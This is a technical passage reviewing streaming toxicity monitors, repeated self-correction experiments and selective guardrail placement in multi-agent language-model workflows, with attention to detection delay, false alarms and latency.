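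These word labels are crude. In "Those filthy people ruined our town", for example, the program would mark "town" as well as "filthy". Li and colleagues chose this method after two others gave worse results, and they acknowledge that it misses some of the ways context makes text harmful. Another weakness is that only 160 of the harmful responses came from harmless prompts, so the monitor had few examples of polite questions that get abusive answers. Catching such answers is one of the main reasons to check outputs.

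During training, one part of the model scores each token and another scores the whole response. The response labels help the model learn how a partial text is likely to continue. An extra penalty encourages the two parts to agree:

−log(1 − h + h × m)

Here h is the score for the whole response and m is the highest score of any token in it. If h is 0.9 but m is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66, because the response as a whole scores as harmful but none of its tokens do. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Without this penalty, the accuracy score of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 97.9 to 92.5. After training, the developers remove the part of the model that scores whole responses.

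The next table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The middle column shows the results of running the full-response classifier after every token on the text generated so far.

| Parameters | Full-response classifier, complete text | Same classifier, unfinished text | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
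| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

False alarms are the main cause of the worse performance in the middle column. The 7-billion-parameter classifier flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it had the complete text, but 36.8% when it checked them token by token. The monitor of the same size flagged 2.3%. An operator who runs an existing classifier on partial responses should therefore measure its false-alarm rate again.

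On average, the monitor flagged harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, and it caught about half of them within the first 10%. The harmful responses in the dataset averaged about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, some of which may already be harmful. An operator who wants no toxic text on the screen still has to hold the text back.

Operators can choose how many tokens the monitor must flag before it stops the response. As Li and colleagues raised this number, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. A higher number also lets the response run longer before the monitor stops it.

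Early detection can speed up corrections even when the application hides the whole response until it passes the check. In the 600-token example, the model would be 18% of the way through its response after about 2.7 seconds. If a monitor stopped it then, a second attempt would finish about 15 seconds after the user's request, instead of 25. The operator would also pay for fewer discarded tokens.

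The monitor did much worse on data from other sources. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the largest version on three public collections of responses. Its F1 on harmful responses averaged 74.5, compared with 97.2 on Li and colleagues' own test data. The public collections are difficult for other guards too, and Qwen3Guard-8B, which examines complete responses, averaged 77.7 on them. The monitor's lower score is therefore due more to the difference in test data than to streaming.

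### Qwen3Guard's token-level version

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, it flags the response only when it labels two consecutive tokens controversial or unsafe.

Its training labels come from a more elaborate procedure than the one for the Streaming Content Monitor. For each harmful response, the developers looked for the first token at which the text became unsafe:

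1. They cut the response off after a given token and had several language models continue it.
2. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard labelled the results. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
3. A larger language model then judged whether the text up to that token was already unsafe, without guessing what would come next.
4. The first token to meet both conditions marked the boundary. That token and everything after it received the label of the whole response.

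The third step is there because a harmless opening can have mostly harmful continuations. For example, "People from that town are" is not yet an insult, even if most models given a hostile prompt would turn it into one.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores about two points lower than the version that checks full responses. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average F1 on English responses was 81.8 with streaming and 83.7 without. Both averages use the better of the guard's two settings, strict or loose, for each benchmark, so an operator who has to pick one setting should expect slightly lower scores.

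To measure the detection delay, the developers asked people to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in 86% of the responses. A flag on the sentence's last word also counts as a success, although the user could have read the whole sentence by then. A second test used 569 outputs that also contained the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and loosely organised. The guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of these outputs. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about 2.6 seconds.

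Fang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop responses before the unsafe text appeared, often near the beginning. They had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and compared it with the point where each guard stopped the response. They attribute the early stops to isolated keywords. They were promoting a competing method, but their finding is compatible with the 86% result if many of the 813 responses became harmful in the first sentence, because a guard that always fired at the start would flag the right sentence in all of those.

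Harmful responses are often harmful from the first token. In the first training set for *HaloGuard 2.0*, this was true of 98% of unsafe responses. A guard can do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. The developers tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version of their guard labelled both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

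The main advantage of a token-level guard is that it processes each token only once. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report compares it with a full-response guard that rechecks all the text so far after every 32 tokens. For a 600-token response, the full-response guard would process about 6,100 tokens in total, or about ten times as many.

### Sentences whose meaning changes at the end

In the sentence "People from that town are all thieves, according to a rumour that the police have disproved," the first seven words are an insult, and the rest makes clear that the insult is false. A guard that has only those seven words has good reason to flag them. Requiring two consecutive flagged tokens would not help, because the misleading part is longer than two tokens.

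A check on complete sentences, as in *SentGuard*, would cover the whole statement, but it could still fail if the denial came in the next sentence. A 200-token chunk would usually contain both sentences, but it might end after "thieves". NeMo's carried context does not solve this problem because it only adds some earlier text to the next check. The current check still lacks the words that follow, and if it blocks the chunk, the next check never runs.

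False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as they do over several different ones. If each check wrongly flagged harmless text 0.1% of the time, 3 independent checks would flag about 0.3% of harmless responses, and 60 would flag 5.8%. Neighbouring checks examine similar text, so the real increase is smaller. But a streaming guard that stops the response at the first flag cannot reverse a false alarm, even if the rest of the sentence would have shown the text to be harmless.

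Evidence on how often this happens is indirect. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming guards tend to block sensitive but harmless content because the later text is not yet available. The rise from 6.7% to 36.8% in Li and colleagues' experiment shows how large the effect can be for a classifier trained only on complete text, but the experiment does not separate misleading openings from other causes, such as unfamiliar fragments.

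Better training data can reduce false alarms. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe halved the false-alarm rate but reduced recall by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. A second attempt trained the guard on 106,043 new responses, pairing each safe one with a similar unsafe response to the same prompt. Across six benchmarks with about 6,360 safe responses, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, or from about 23% to 14%. The benchmarks contain many responses on sensitive subjects, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be lower. The new training mainly targeted false alarms caused by the prompt, so a guard could improve on those and still misjudge responses with misleading openings.

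An operator can test for the problem by writing pairs of sentences that start the same way and end differently, then recording where the guard stops each one. The test matters most for applications that show text before checking it. If the guard stops the example sentence after "thieves", the insult stays on the user's screen without the words that reject it.

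## Experiments on repeated correction

The worked examples of correction rounds assumed that the check would flag 30% of new attempts. Several experiments have measured how much toxicity falls when a model's text is corrected one or more times. In some, an outside tool scores the text and the model uses the score to revise it. In others, a second model trained for the purpose rewrites the text. A model can also revise its own text given only a general instruction.

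Most of these researchers corrected all or nearly all of a model's outputs, whereas a guardrail corrects only the few responses it flags. They reported how far toxicity fell across a whole set of texts. Few researchers reported how often correction made a flagged response acceptable, which an operator also needs to know.

### The worst of 25 samples

Many of the experiments use RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of text openings that a model has to continue. Researchers often generate 25 continuations for each prompt and score them all with Perspective. They then report two figures:

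- The average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic, usually meaning that it scores above 0.5.

Suppose a test has two prompts and 50 continuations in total. The highest score is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.3 for the other, and every other continuation scores below 0.5. The average maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one continuation is toxic.

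Both figures therefore make a model look much more toxic than it would to a user who receives only one response. If every prompt carries the same risk, a toxicity probability of 19% means about 0.85% of single responses are toxic, because 1 − 0.9915²⁵ is about 0.19. The share is higher if a few prompts produce most of the toxic responses.

### A second model trained to correct

An early experiment by Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, used two copies of GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards. One copy wrote the text and the other corrected it, so the model did not correct itself in the usual sense. The researchers trained the corrector in a loop:

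1. The first model wrote several continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scored them.
2. A program paired more toxic continuations with less toxic ones for the same prompt.
3. The corrector learned to turn the more toxic text in each pair into the less toxic one.
4. The corrector's own attempts joined the pool, and the program formed new pairs.

The program chose pairs with a probability proportional to exp(α × improvement + β × similarity). A larger α favours pairs with a bigger fall in toxicity, while a larger β favours pairs with similar wording. The similarity term helps train the corrector to edit the text instead of writing something unrelated.

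In the test, the corrector made up to three corrections to continuations of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The toxicity probability fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. When the corrector also received feedback from Perspective on which kind of toxicity scored highest, such as profanity or identity attack, the probability fell to 2.0%. The corrected text was almost as fluent as the original. Welleck and colleagues published a graph in which toxicity falls with repeated corrections, but they didn't give numbers for the individual rounds.

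They also used the same corrector, without retraining, on text from much larger models. For an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, the toxicity figure fell from 0.275 to 0.023. An operator might therefore be able to use a small, fast model for rewrites, which would make a correction round faster than generating the text again with the main model.

### An outside score as a guide

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and gave it feedback from Perspective. After each attempt, the program reported the highest-scoring type of toxicity in a short sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then wrote a new version. The loop stopped when the overall toxicity score fell below 10%, or after four corrections.

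The researchers tested two OpenAI models from early 2023 on 1,000 non-toxic prompts. In a second version of the test, the model estimated toxicity scores itself instead of receiving them from Perspective. The table includes results from Welleck and colleagues for reference.

| System | Corrections allowed | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large | 0 | 0.527 | 52.0% |
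| GPT-2 Large with trained corrector | 3 | 0.171 | 2.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0 | 0.325 | 19.2% |
| ChatGPT with Perspective scores | 4 | 0.173 | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT with its own scores | 4 | 0.339 | 22.3% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 0 | 0.344 | 21.0% |
| Text-Davinci-003 with Perspective scores | 4 | 0.180 | 4.5% |
| Text-Davinci-003 with its own scores | 4 | 0.353 | 22.7% |

When ChatGPT corrected its outputs using Perspective's scores, its toxicity probability fell by 79%. The probability rose slightly when ChatGPT used its own scores, though with 1,000 prompts the increase could be due to chance. The extra rounds helped only when something outside the model identified the problem.

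The experiment used Perspective to provide feedback, decide when to stop and measure the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from text that gets better Perspective scores without seeming better to readers. The trained corrector has a similar advantage because Perspective scores determined its training pairs.

The 10% stopping rule is also much stricter than the 50% cut-off for counting a continuation as toxic, so the loop kept correcting text that most guardrails would let through. Four rounds did not always get the score below 10%. If they had, the average maximum toxicity for ChatGPT would have been below 0.10, but it was 0.173.

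Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds of correction usually bring most of the benefit. They drew this conclusion from all their tasks, including general-knowledge questions and mathematics, and they show the toxicity results for each round only in a graph.

They also compared feedback with plain retries, but only on the general-knowledge questions, where revising a wrong answer with feedback beat choosing the best of several fresh answers by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points. A similar test on toxicity would be valuable because a retry needs no feedback. If a prompt produces toxic text once in 25 attempts, a retry has a 96% chance of being acceptable.

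### A model revising its own text

In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) found that GPT-3.5 could reduce the toxicity of its own output without outside scores. He tested it on the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The first instruction already asked for a non-toxic continuation, and each later one asked the model to evaluate the toxicity of its sentence and write a less toxic version. He ran seven such steps because more would have exceeded the model's context window.

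The average Perspective score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 after one correction step at a low-randomness setting, and from 0.27 to 0.17 at a higher-randomness setting. Krishna describes this as a fall of 40 to 45%, although the rounded averages give 42% and 37%. Most of the total reduction came in the early steps.

After the first step, about 70% of the texts scored lower and about 10% scored higher. The share that got worse increased in later steps but always stayed smaller than the share that improved. The increase may be partly due to chance, because a small random change in wording is more likely to raise a score that is already low.

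These results seem to conflict with those of Gou and colleagues, who saw no improvement when ChatGPT relied on its own scores, but the tests differed. Krishna used harder prompts, which left more room for improvement, and reported the average score instead of the worst of 25. He also told the model to write a less toxic version every time, whereas in Gou and colleagues' experiment, a model that underestimated the toxicity of its text could end the loop without changing anything.

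Krishna also reports a single example in which the text still scored above 0.7 after seven steps. The prompt contained an insult, and the instructions required the model to repeat the prompt in its final sentence. The model's own continuation was a polite remark about sign language, so revising it could not have removed the insult from the text that Perspective scored.

In a second example, the score fell to 0.1 after one step, although the final sentence still began with the prompt's swearing. The model's reply also contained a clean alternative sentence, and Perspective may have scored that instead. A test of an output guardrail should score only the text the model adds, or allow the model to change the whole sentence.

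### Levelling off over ten rounds

*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten rounds with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and instructions much like Krishna's. Toxicity fell over the first rounds and then levelled off, on average within six. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presented largely the same experiments, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

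The curves are graphed without printed values, so it is unclear how much the fourth round added to the third. The number of rounds needed also depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, performance peaked in the first round and then stayed level. The researchers suggest that free text needs more rounds because there are many more ways to write it.

To explain the levelling off, the researchers trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the model's internal values that separates toxic from non-toxic text. Over successive rounds, these values moved towards the non-toxic side and then settled. The model's uncertainty also fell, meaning that if it wrote several versions, their meanings varied less. Once the versions are nearly alike, another round changes little.

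The researchers then used the change in the internal signal between pairs of rounds to predict whether uncertainty had fallen or risen, and they were right 83% of the time. The two measures therefore tend to change together, but this does not prove that one causes the other.

The 2024 paper adds a mathematical argument for why the first instruction matters most. Each round multiplies the probability of a non-toxic orientation by two numbers below 1, one for the instruction and one for the model's last output. If those numbers were 0.9 and 0.8, each round would reduce the probability to 72% of its previous value, leaving 19% of the starting value after five rounds.

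The argument treats the question, the instruction and the output as independent, but the language model produces the output from the other two. It also pushes the probability of the non-toxic orientation towards zero, although the model of the process allows only two orientations, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The 2025 paper leaves out this derivation, and the measured curves are better evidence for levelling off.

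In another test, Liu and colleagues instructed the model at rounds 2, 5 and 8 to be more toxic. The internal signal moved towards toxicity at once, despite the earlier corrections. A successful correction therefore gives no lasting protection, and a chatbot operator still has to check the next response in the conversation.

### Rewriting to prepare training data

The methods described so far can all act on a response before a user receives it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) instead uses corrections to train the model. Its method, Self-Reflective Detoxification, produces pairs of toxic and rewritten texts and trains the model to prefer the rewritten ones.

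The model first reviews its own output and compiles a list of words that often appear in toxic passages. For Llama 3.1, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". While the model generates text for the training set, the process works as follows:

1. A program compares each new word with the list. If the word is not there, generation continues.
2. If the word is on the list, the model judges whether the text so far is toxic.
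3. If it is, the model rewrites the text and continues from the new version.
4. The program saves the original and the rewrite as a training pair.

The first two steps form a cascade, because the word list spares the model from judging its text after every word.

Zhang and colleagues compared this process with plain self-correction on 3,000 toxic prompts. In the plain version, the model reasoned step by step about a safe reply before writing it. The next table gives the share of texts that scored above 50% on Perspective. The last two columns come from a separate test with 4,000 prompts, after training on pairs from 20,000 prompts.

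| Model | Plain self-correction | Rewrites for training | Live responses before training | Live responses after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15% | 0.00% | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.25% | 0.00% | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.07% | 0.00% | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.07% | 0.00% | 37.1% | 13.7% |

The zeros are for the rewritten training texts. The trained models still gave toxic responses to between 8% and 21.5% of the test prompts, which came from a collection of mostly implicit hate. An operator using such a model would still need to check its outputs.

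The rewriting results are also encouraging for live correction. When the model judged a text to be toxic and rewrote it once, the rewrite almost always scored below 50% on Perspective. Plain self-correction did nearly as well, leaving about 2 to 38 toxic texts per 3,000. However, some of the texts the model rewrote may already have scored below 50%. Results were worse on another dataset, ParaDetox, where a different classifier still labelled about 9% of the rewrites as toxic.

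### Checking for toxicity and meaning

An empty sentence can pass a toxicity check, so a correction system also needs to check that the rewrite still says what it should. In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this second check part of the rule for when to stop correcting. Their system corrects posts written by people in English, Chinese and Korean, and the same design could handle a chatbot's responses.

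A detector first marks the harmful passages in a post and rates each as mild or strong. A language model then rewrites the post using these markings. The detector checks the rewrite for toxicity, and BERTScore measures how similar its meaning is to the original by comparing numerical representations of the words. If either result misses its threshold, the model criticises its own rewrite and tries again, up to three times in all.

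The following example applies this kind of rule to a shop's chatbot, using invented scores. A customer has asked for a refund on a pair of shoes. A response passes if its toxicity is below 0.5 and its similarity to the first response is at least 0.85.

| Version | Text | Toxicity | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| First response | "Only a fool would expect a refund on worn shoes, but you can exchange them until Friday." | 0.62 | – | Flagged |
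| First rewrite | "Thank you for your question. We value every customer." | 0.02 | 0.40 | Fails on meaning |
| Second rewrite | "We can't refund worn shoes, but you can exchange them until Friday." | 0.03 | 0.91 | Passes |

With only a toxicity check, the customer would receive the first rewrite and learn nothing about refunds or exchanges. The check on meaning requires another round. With the timings from the earlier examples, the second rewrite would arrive after 6.15 seconds plus the time for the similarity checks, compared with 4.1 seconds for the first.

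A similarity score can also miss a serious error. "We can refund worn shoes, but you can't exchange them until Friday" uses almost the same words as the correct answer and might score just as well. An operator would need a more careful comparison, such as an LLM judge that checks each claim, for refunds, medical advice and other subjects where one word can reverse the answer.

Park and colleagues tested how much the markings and the repeated attempts helped. They used a toxicity score and BERTScore, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each rewrite from 1 to 5.

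| Method | Toxicity score | BERTScore | Judge: meaning kept | Judge: toxicity removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewrite without markings | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| Rewrite with markings | 0.35 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| With markings and repeated attempts | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

Repeated attempts reduced the toxicity score from 0.35 to 0.25. BERTScore fell slightly, but the judge's rating for meaning rose slightly, so it is unclear whether the extra attempts lost any meaning. Even the best average rating, 3.19, is close to the level that the judge's instructions define as preserving only some of the meaning. In a separate graph of results by iteration, further attempts often lowered both toxicity and similarity.

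The same detector marks the harmful passages and decides whether the rewrite is clean, so it may approve an insult it missed the first time, and more rounds cannot fix this. It also ignores marked passages shorter than two tokens because these are often mistakes, so it could miss a single-word slur. Using a different classifier for the second check would reduce this risk.

### What a correction can spoil

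One example from AEGIS is a Chinese post stating that disabled people are a burden to society. The system changed "a burden to" to "a part of", which turns a hateful statement into a friendly one. If a person wrote the post, the system has attributed to them an opinion they may not hold. If a chatbot wrote it, there was little worth preserving, and answering the user's question directly would have been better. Similarity to the first response is therefore a poor goal when the main claim is the problem.

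Zhang and colleagues' rewrites had an average similarity of 0.79 to the original, compared with 0.93 for ParaDetox, whose human-written pairs change as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues chose to rewrite whole sentences instead of replacing individual words, and their rewrites were more fluent. Rewriting whole sentences suits training data better than a chatbot that has to keep a price or a date intact.

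Corrections can also make text bland. The rewriting instructions from Zhang and colleagues call for positive language that focuses on growth instead of criticism. In one of their examples, "That idea is dumb and won't work" becomes "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective". This removes the insult but also the warning that the idea will fail. An engineer who asked a chatbot to review a design would be worse off without that warning. "That idea won't work" would be just as acceptable and keep the warning.

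Another of their examples replaces a statement that a man is weak and can't handle anything with the claim that he is working on his resilience, which nothing in the original supports. A toxicity check would pass the new sentence, and a similarity check might too, because both sentences are about how well he copes.

The comparison systems that Park and colleagues tested provide evidence that a correction can lower a toxicity score without removing the abuse. A small model trained on ParaDetox had a toxicity score of 0.34, lower than the 0.40 of another system, DetoxLLM. But the judge rated the ParaDetox model only 1.53 out of 5 for toxicity removed, compared with 4.90 for DetoxLLM. By the judge's ratings, most of the offensive language remained in the ParaDetox model's output. The judge could be wrong, but a gap that large is a good reason to have people read a sample of the corrected responses.

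A vague instruction to reconsider can itself introduce errors. Krishna also asked GPT-3.5 to re-examine its answers to factual questions. After the first request, the model changed about 45% of its answers from right to wrong and only about 15% from wrong to right. Newer models may keep more of their correct answers. It is safer to tell the model exactly what to change, for example to remove the insult and leave the facts as they are.

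### How many rounds the evidence supports

The experiments set very different limits and seldom report what each round achieved.

| Study | Most corrections | When correction stops | Published results by round |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues | 3 | At the limit | Graph |
| Gou and colleagues | 4 | Perspective score below 10% | Graph |
| Krishna | 7 | At the limit | Averages for the first step, then graphs |
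| Liu and colleagues | 10 | At the limit | Graph |
| Park and colleagues | 3 | Toxicity and meaning both pass | Graph |

The evidence is strongest for a single round of correction. Krishna's largest gains came in the early rounds, and one rewrite was nearly always enough in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) also corrected each flagged answer only once in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, but they tested mathematics and science questions, not toxicity.

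Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds of correction bring most of the benefit, which reasonably supports using a second round. The evidence for a third is weaker because their finding combines several tasks. The most successful test with outside scores included a fourth round, but no published figure separates its effect from that of the first three. A guardrail can stop as soon as a response is acceptable, so the six rounds that Zephyr-7B needed to level off are a poor target.

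The gain from a later round also depends on how many prompts keep producing flagged responses. The next table shows how many of 1,000 flagged responses become acceptable under the two earlier assumptions about repeated flags. In the first, every new attempt has a 30% chance of another flag. In the second, that chance is 10% for three quarters of the prompts and 90% for the rest.

| Round | Same 30% risk for every prompt | Some stubborn prompts |
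|---|---:|---:|
| First | 700 | 700 |
| Second | 210 | 90 |
| Third | 63 | 27 |
| Fourth | 19 | 19 |
| Still flagged after four | 8 | 164 |

With stubborn prompts, the second round takes 300 model calls to fix 90 responses, about 3 calls each, while the fourth takes 183 calls to fix 19, almost 10 each. After the second round, it would often be better to block the response and apologize politely. An operator can check which column better matches their own traffic by recording how many flagged responses pass after each round. LangChain4j and Guardrails AI default to one correction, which is a sensible starting point.

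None of these experiments measured how long a user would wait for a toxicity correction. Welleck and colleagues timed their corrector only on a task in which the model had to write a sentence containing certain words. GPT-2 alone took 0.20 seconds, and adding up to three corrections raised the time to 0.80 seconds, about as long as four generations of equal length would take. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their system requires extra computation but give no timings.

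Zhang and colleagues report that processing 3,000 prompts took from 3.0 hours for a model with 3 billion parameters to 11.1 hours for one with 14 billion, an average of 3.6 to 13.3 seconds per prompt. These times include the original generation, the checks and the rewrites. They give no time for generation alone, so the delay due to correction is unknown. The software was preparing training data, so no user was waiting for a reply.

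## An experiment that guarded every call in multi-agent workflows

A multi-agent workflow can call a language model many times before the user receives anything. A trip planner, for example, might have one agent find places to visit, another choose activities and a third write the itinerary. If the operator checks every agent's output, each check adds to the user's wait.

Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) at Fujitsu Research of Europe developed CAIR, a method for ranking agents by their influence on a workflow's final output. To demonstrate it, they timed workflows with a toxicity guardrail on every call and with one on only half of the agents. The guardrail included correction rounds, so the results provide some of the timing missing from the correction experiments, but they do not separate the time spent on corrections from the time spent on checks.

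### Eleven checks for each output

The guardrail suite uses GPT-4o to check each output with eleven separate questions, one for each kind of toxicity: harm, hate speech, violence, sexual content, self-harm, terrorism or extremism, exploitation, drug use, harassment, political or religious incitement, and dangerous instructions. The prompt gives a definition and some examples, and tells the model to answer only "Yes" or "No". A single "Yes" flags the output. These categories cover much more than rudeness, so a polite paragraph about taking drugs could be flagged.

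When the suite flags an output, it applies three rounds of correction. The appendix describes mild, moderate and strong rewrites and gives the instructions for the mild one. The model must replace toxic language with respectful wording, keep the facts and sentence structure, and stay within 10% of the original length. The rewrite must also keep the original format, which matters because the next agent in the workflow may be unable to read any other.

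Giloni and colleagues do not say whether the suite checks the text again after each rewrite, or what happens if the text still fails after the strong rewrite. These details greatly affect the number of calls.

| Case | Checks | Rewrites | Guardrail calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One clean output | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Six clean outputs | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| One flagged output, three rewrites, no rechecks | 11 | 3 | 14 |
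| One flagged output, three rewrites, all fully rechecked | 44 | 3 | 47 |

A workflow with six agents therefore needs 66 guardrail calls in addition to the agents' own calls, even when nothing is wrong. Rechecking seems the more likely design, because a mild first rewrite would serve little purpose if a strong one always followed.

The paper also does not say whether the eleven checks run in parallel. If each check took 0.6 seconds, like the LLM judge in the earlier examples, checking six outputs would take almost 40 seconds with the checks in series, or 3.6 seconds with them in parallel.

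False alarms could add corrections to harmless requests. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable outputs and the mistakes were independent, almost half of all harmless six-agent runs would have at least one needless correction. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for the suite.

### How CAIR ranks agents

CAIR measures how much a workflow's result changes when a different text takes the place of one agent's output. The operator first supplies a typical query for each task that the workflow can perform. For each query, the software then follows these steps:

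1. It runs the workflow and records each agent's input and output.
2. A language model replaces one agent's output with a plausible text that differs from it as much as possible.
3. The rest of the workflow runs again with the replacement.
4. The software measures the change in the final output and in the sequence of agents.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other agent call.

The influence score for each call is

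α × (F − r × A) + β × E

F is the change in the final output, and A is the change the replacement made to the agent's own output. The software measures both by comparing embeddings. The variable r is the share of agent calls not yet completed, including the current one. E is the number of changes to the sequence of agents, such as an extra or missing agent. Giloni and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.4, and recommend a higher β for workflows in which agents have more freedom to choose what runs next. If an agent runs several times, it keeps its highest score.

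Suppose a gift-suggestion workflow has four agents in a fixed chain, and the software replaces the second agent's output. Three of the four calls are not yet complete, so r is 0.75. E is zero because the chain cannot change. If A is 0.6 and F is 0.7, the score is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.75 × 0.6), or 0.15.

Subtracting r × A partly corrects for how drastic the replacement was, but it also favours agents near the end of the chain. If A and F were both 0.6 for every agent in this chain, the first would score 0 and the last 0.27. Late agents also ranked highly in fixed chains under the paper's other ranking methods, so the formula is not the only reason for the pattern. The pattern is useful for a toxicity guardrail because the last agent usually writes the text that the user receives.

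The analysis is slow, but the operator can do it before the workflow goes live. A query that triggers J agent calls requires about J(J + 1)/2 calls to analyse. The longest analysis in the study took 1,466 seconds (about 24 minutes) for a story-writing workflow with 13 agent calls, which works out to 91 calls for the analysis. The researchers estimate that analysing a much larger system, with 15 typical queries and 70 agent calls per query, would take about a week. An operator who adds a task has to analyse only that task, but changing an agent's instructions could make the existing rankings outdated.

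When a user sends a new query, the software finds the stored query with the most similar embedding and uses that query's ranking. This takes far less time than one call to a language model. In a demonstration with a gift-suggestion workflow, the software matched all ten new queries to the right task. But the operator has to supply good typical queries, because a task missing from the list would receive another task's ranking.

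### Guarding half of the agents

The guardrail test covered nine workflows in three architectures. In a sequential workflow, each agent passes its output to the next. In an orchestrator workflow, a central agent chooses which agent runs next, and each agent reports back to it. In a router workflow, the first agent picks one of several fixed chains.

For each workflow, Giloni and colleagues compared guarding every agent with guarding only the top-ranked half. They ranked the agents with CAIR and with a slower method, classical feature importance (CFI). CFI trains a statistical model to predict the final output from each agent's contribution, then measures how much each contribution affects the prediction. It needs at least 150 recorded runs of each task.

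The table shows how much total time fell and how effectiveness changed, both compared with guarding every agent. Effectiveness is the share of final outputs that are non-toxic.

| Architecture | Time saved with CAIR | Effectiveness with CAIR | Time saved with CFI | Effectiveness with CFI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequential | 25.49% | +1.13% | 28.24% | −11.75% |
| Orchestrator | 17.92% | −13.20% | 14.72% | −17.71% |
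| Router | 39.75% | −2.22% | 36.52% | −3.89% |
| Average | 27.72% | −4.76% | 26.49% | −11.12% |

On average, guarding half of the agents, chosen using CAIR's rankings, saved more than a quarter of the time and reduced effectiveness by 4.76%, but the results differed greatly between architectures. Selective guarding looks attractive for router workflows, where it saved the most time and reduced effectiveness only a little. It saved the least time in orchestrator workflows, where it also reduced effectiveness by far the most.

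The orchestrator probably explains much of that poor result. CAIR, CFI and a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others always ranked the same agent as most influential in these workflows. That agent is almost certainly the orchestrator, since everything passes through it. If the orchestrator runs four times in a task and three other agents run once each, guarding the orchestrator and one other agent covers half of the agents but five of the seven calls. Many of those checks would examine a decision about which agent runs next, which is unlikely to contain an insult, while two agents that write text would have no guardrail.

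In sequential workflows, effectiveness rose slightly with fewer guardrails. A rewrite could occasionally make a later output worse, but chance is a more likely explanation. The paper gives no margins of error for the guardrail results. If the test included three router workflows, for example, they would have received 90 to 270 toxic queries from the dataset. With 90 queries and a non-toxic rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so a change of 2.22% could easily be noise.

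The gap between CAIR and CFI in sequential workflows is also hard to explain. Across all ten sequential workflows in the dataset, the two methods chose the same top three agents for 76% of queries. If the overlap was similar in the guardrail test, and guarding half of the agents meant guarding three, the two methods guarded the same agents most of the time. To produce an overall gap of almost 13 points in effectiveness, they would have to differ by more than 50 points on the remaining queries. The overlap may have been smaller in the workflows used for the guardrail test, but this result is weak evidence that CAIR's rankings are safer than CFI's.

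### How much time full guarding adds

Giloni and colleagues estimate that guarding every call could triple a workflow's total time, but they did not measure this. The measured saving allows a rough check of the estimate.

Let the unguarded workflow take 1 unit of time and let guarding every agent add D. If all agents take equally long to guard, guarding half of them adds D/2, so the share of time saved is

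(D/2) / (1 + D)

If guarding half of the agents instead of all of them saves 27.72% of the total time, D is about 1.24, and full guarding would multiply the total time by about 2.2. A workflow that takes 30 seconds without guards would take about 67 seconds with every agent guarded and 49 seconds with half of them guarded. If full guarding had tripled the time, guarding only half of the agents would have saved 33%.

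The assumption of equal guarding times is doubtful, because the same calculation gives a factor of 2.0 for sequential workflows, 1.6 for orchestrator workflows and 4.9 for router workflows. Counting calls instead of agents brings these figures closer together. The orchestrator factor would be 2.7 if selective guarding skipped two of seven calls, as in the example above, and the router factor would be 3.0 if it skipped three of five. Tripling is therefore plausible for some workflows, though 2.2 is a better guess for the average.

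This calculation also assumes that the 27.72% saving is a reduction in inference time. The researchers define it that way, but their graph shows added delay. If the figure were a reduction in added delay alone, the total time could not be calculated from it.

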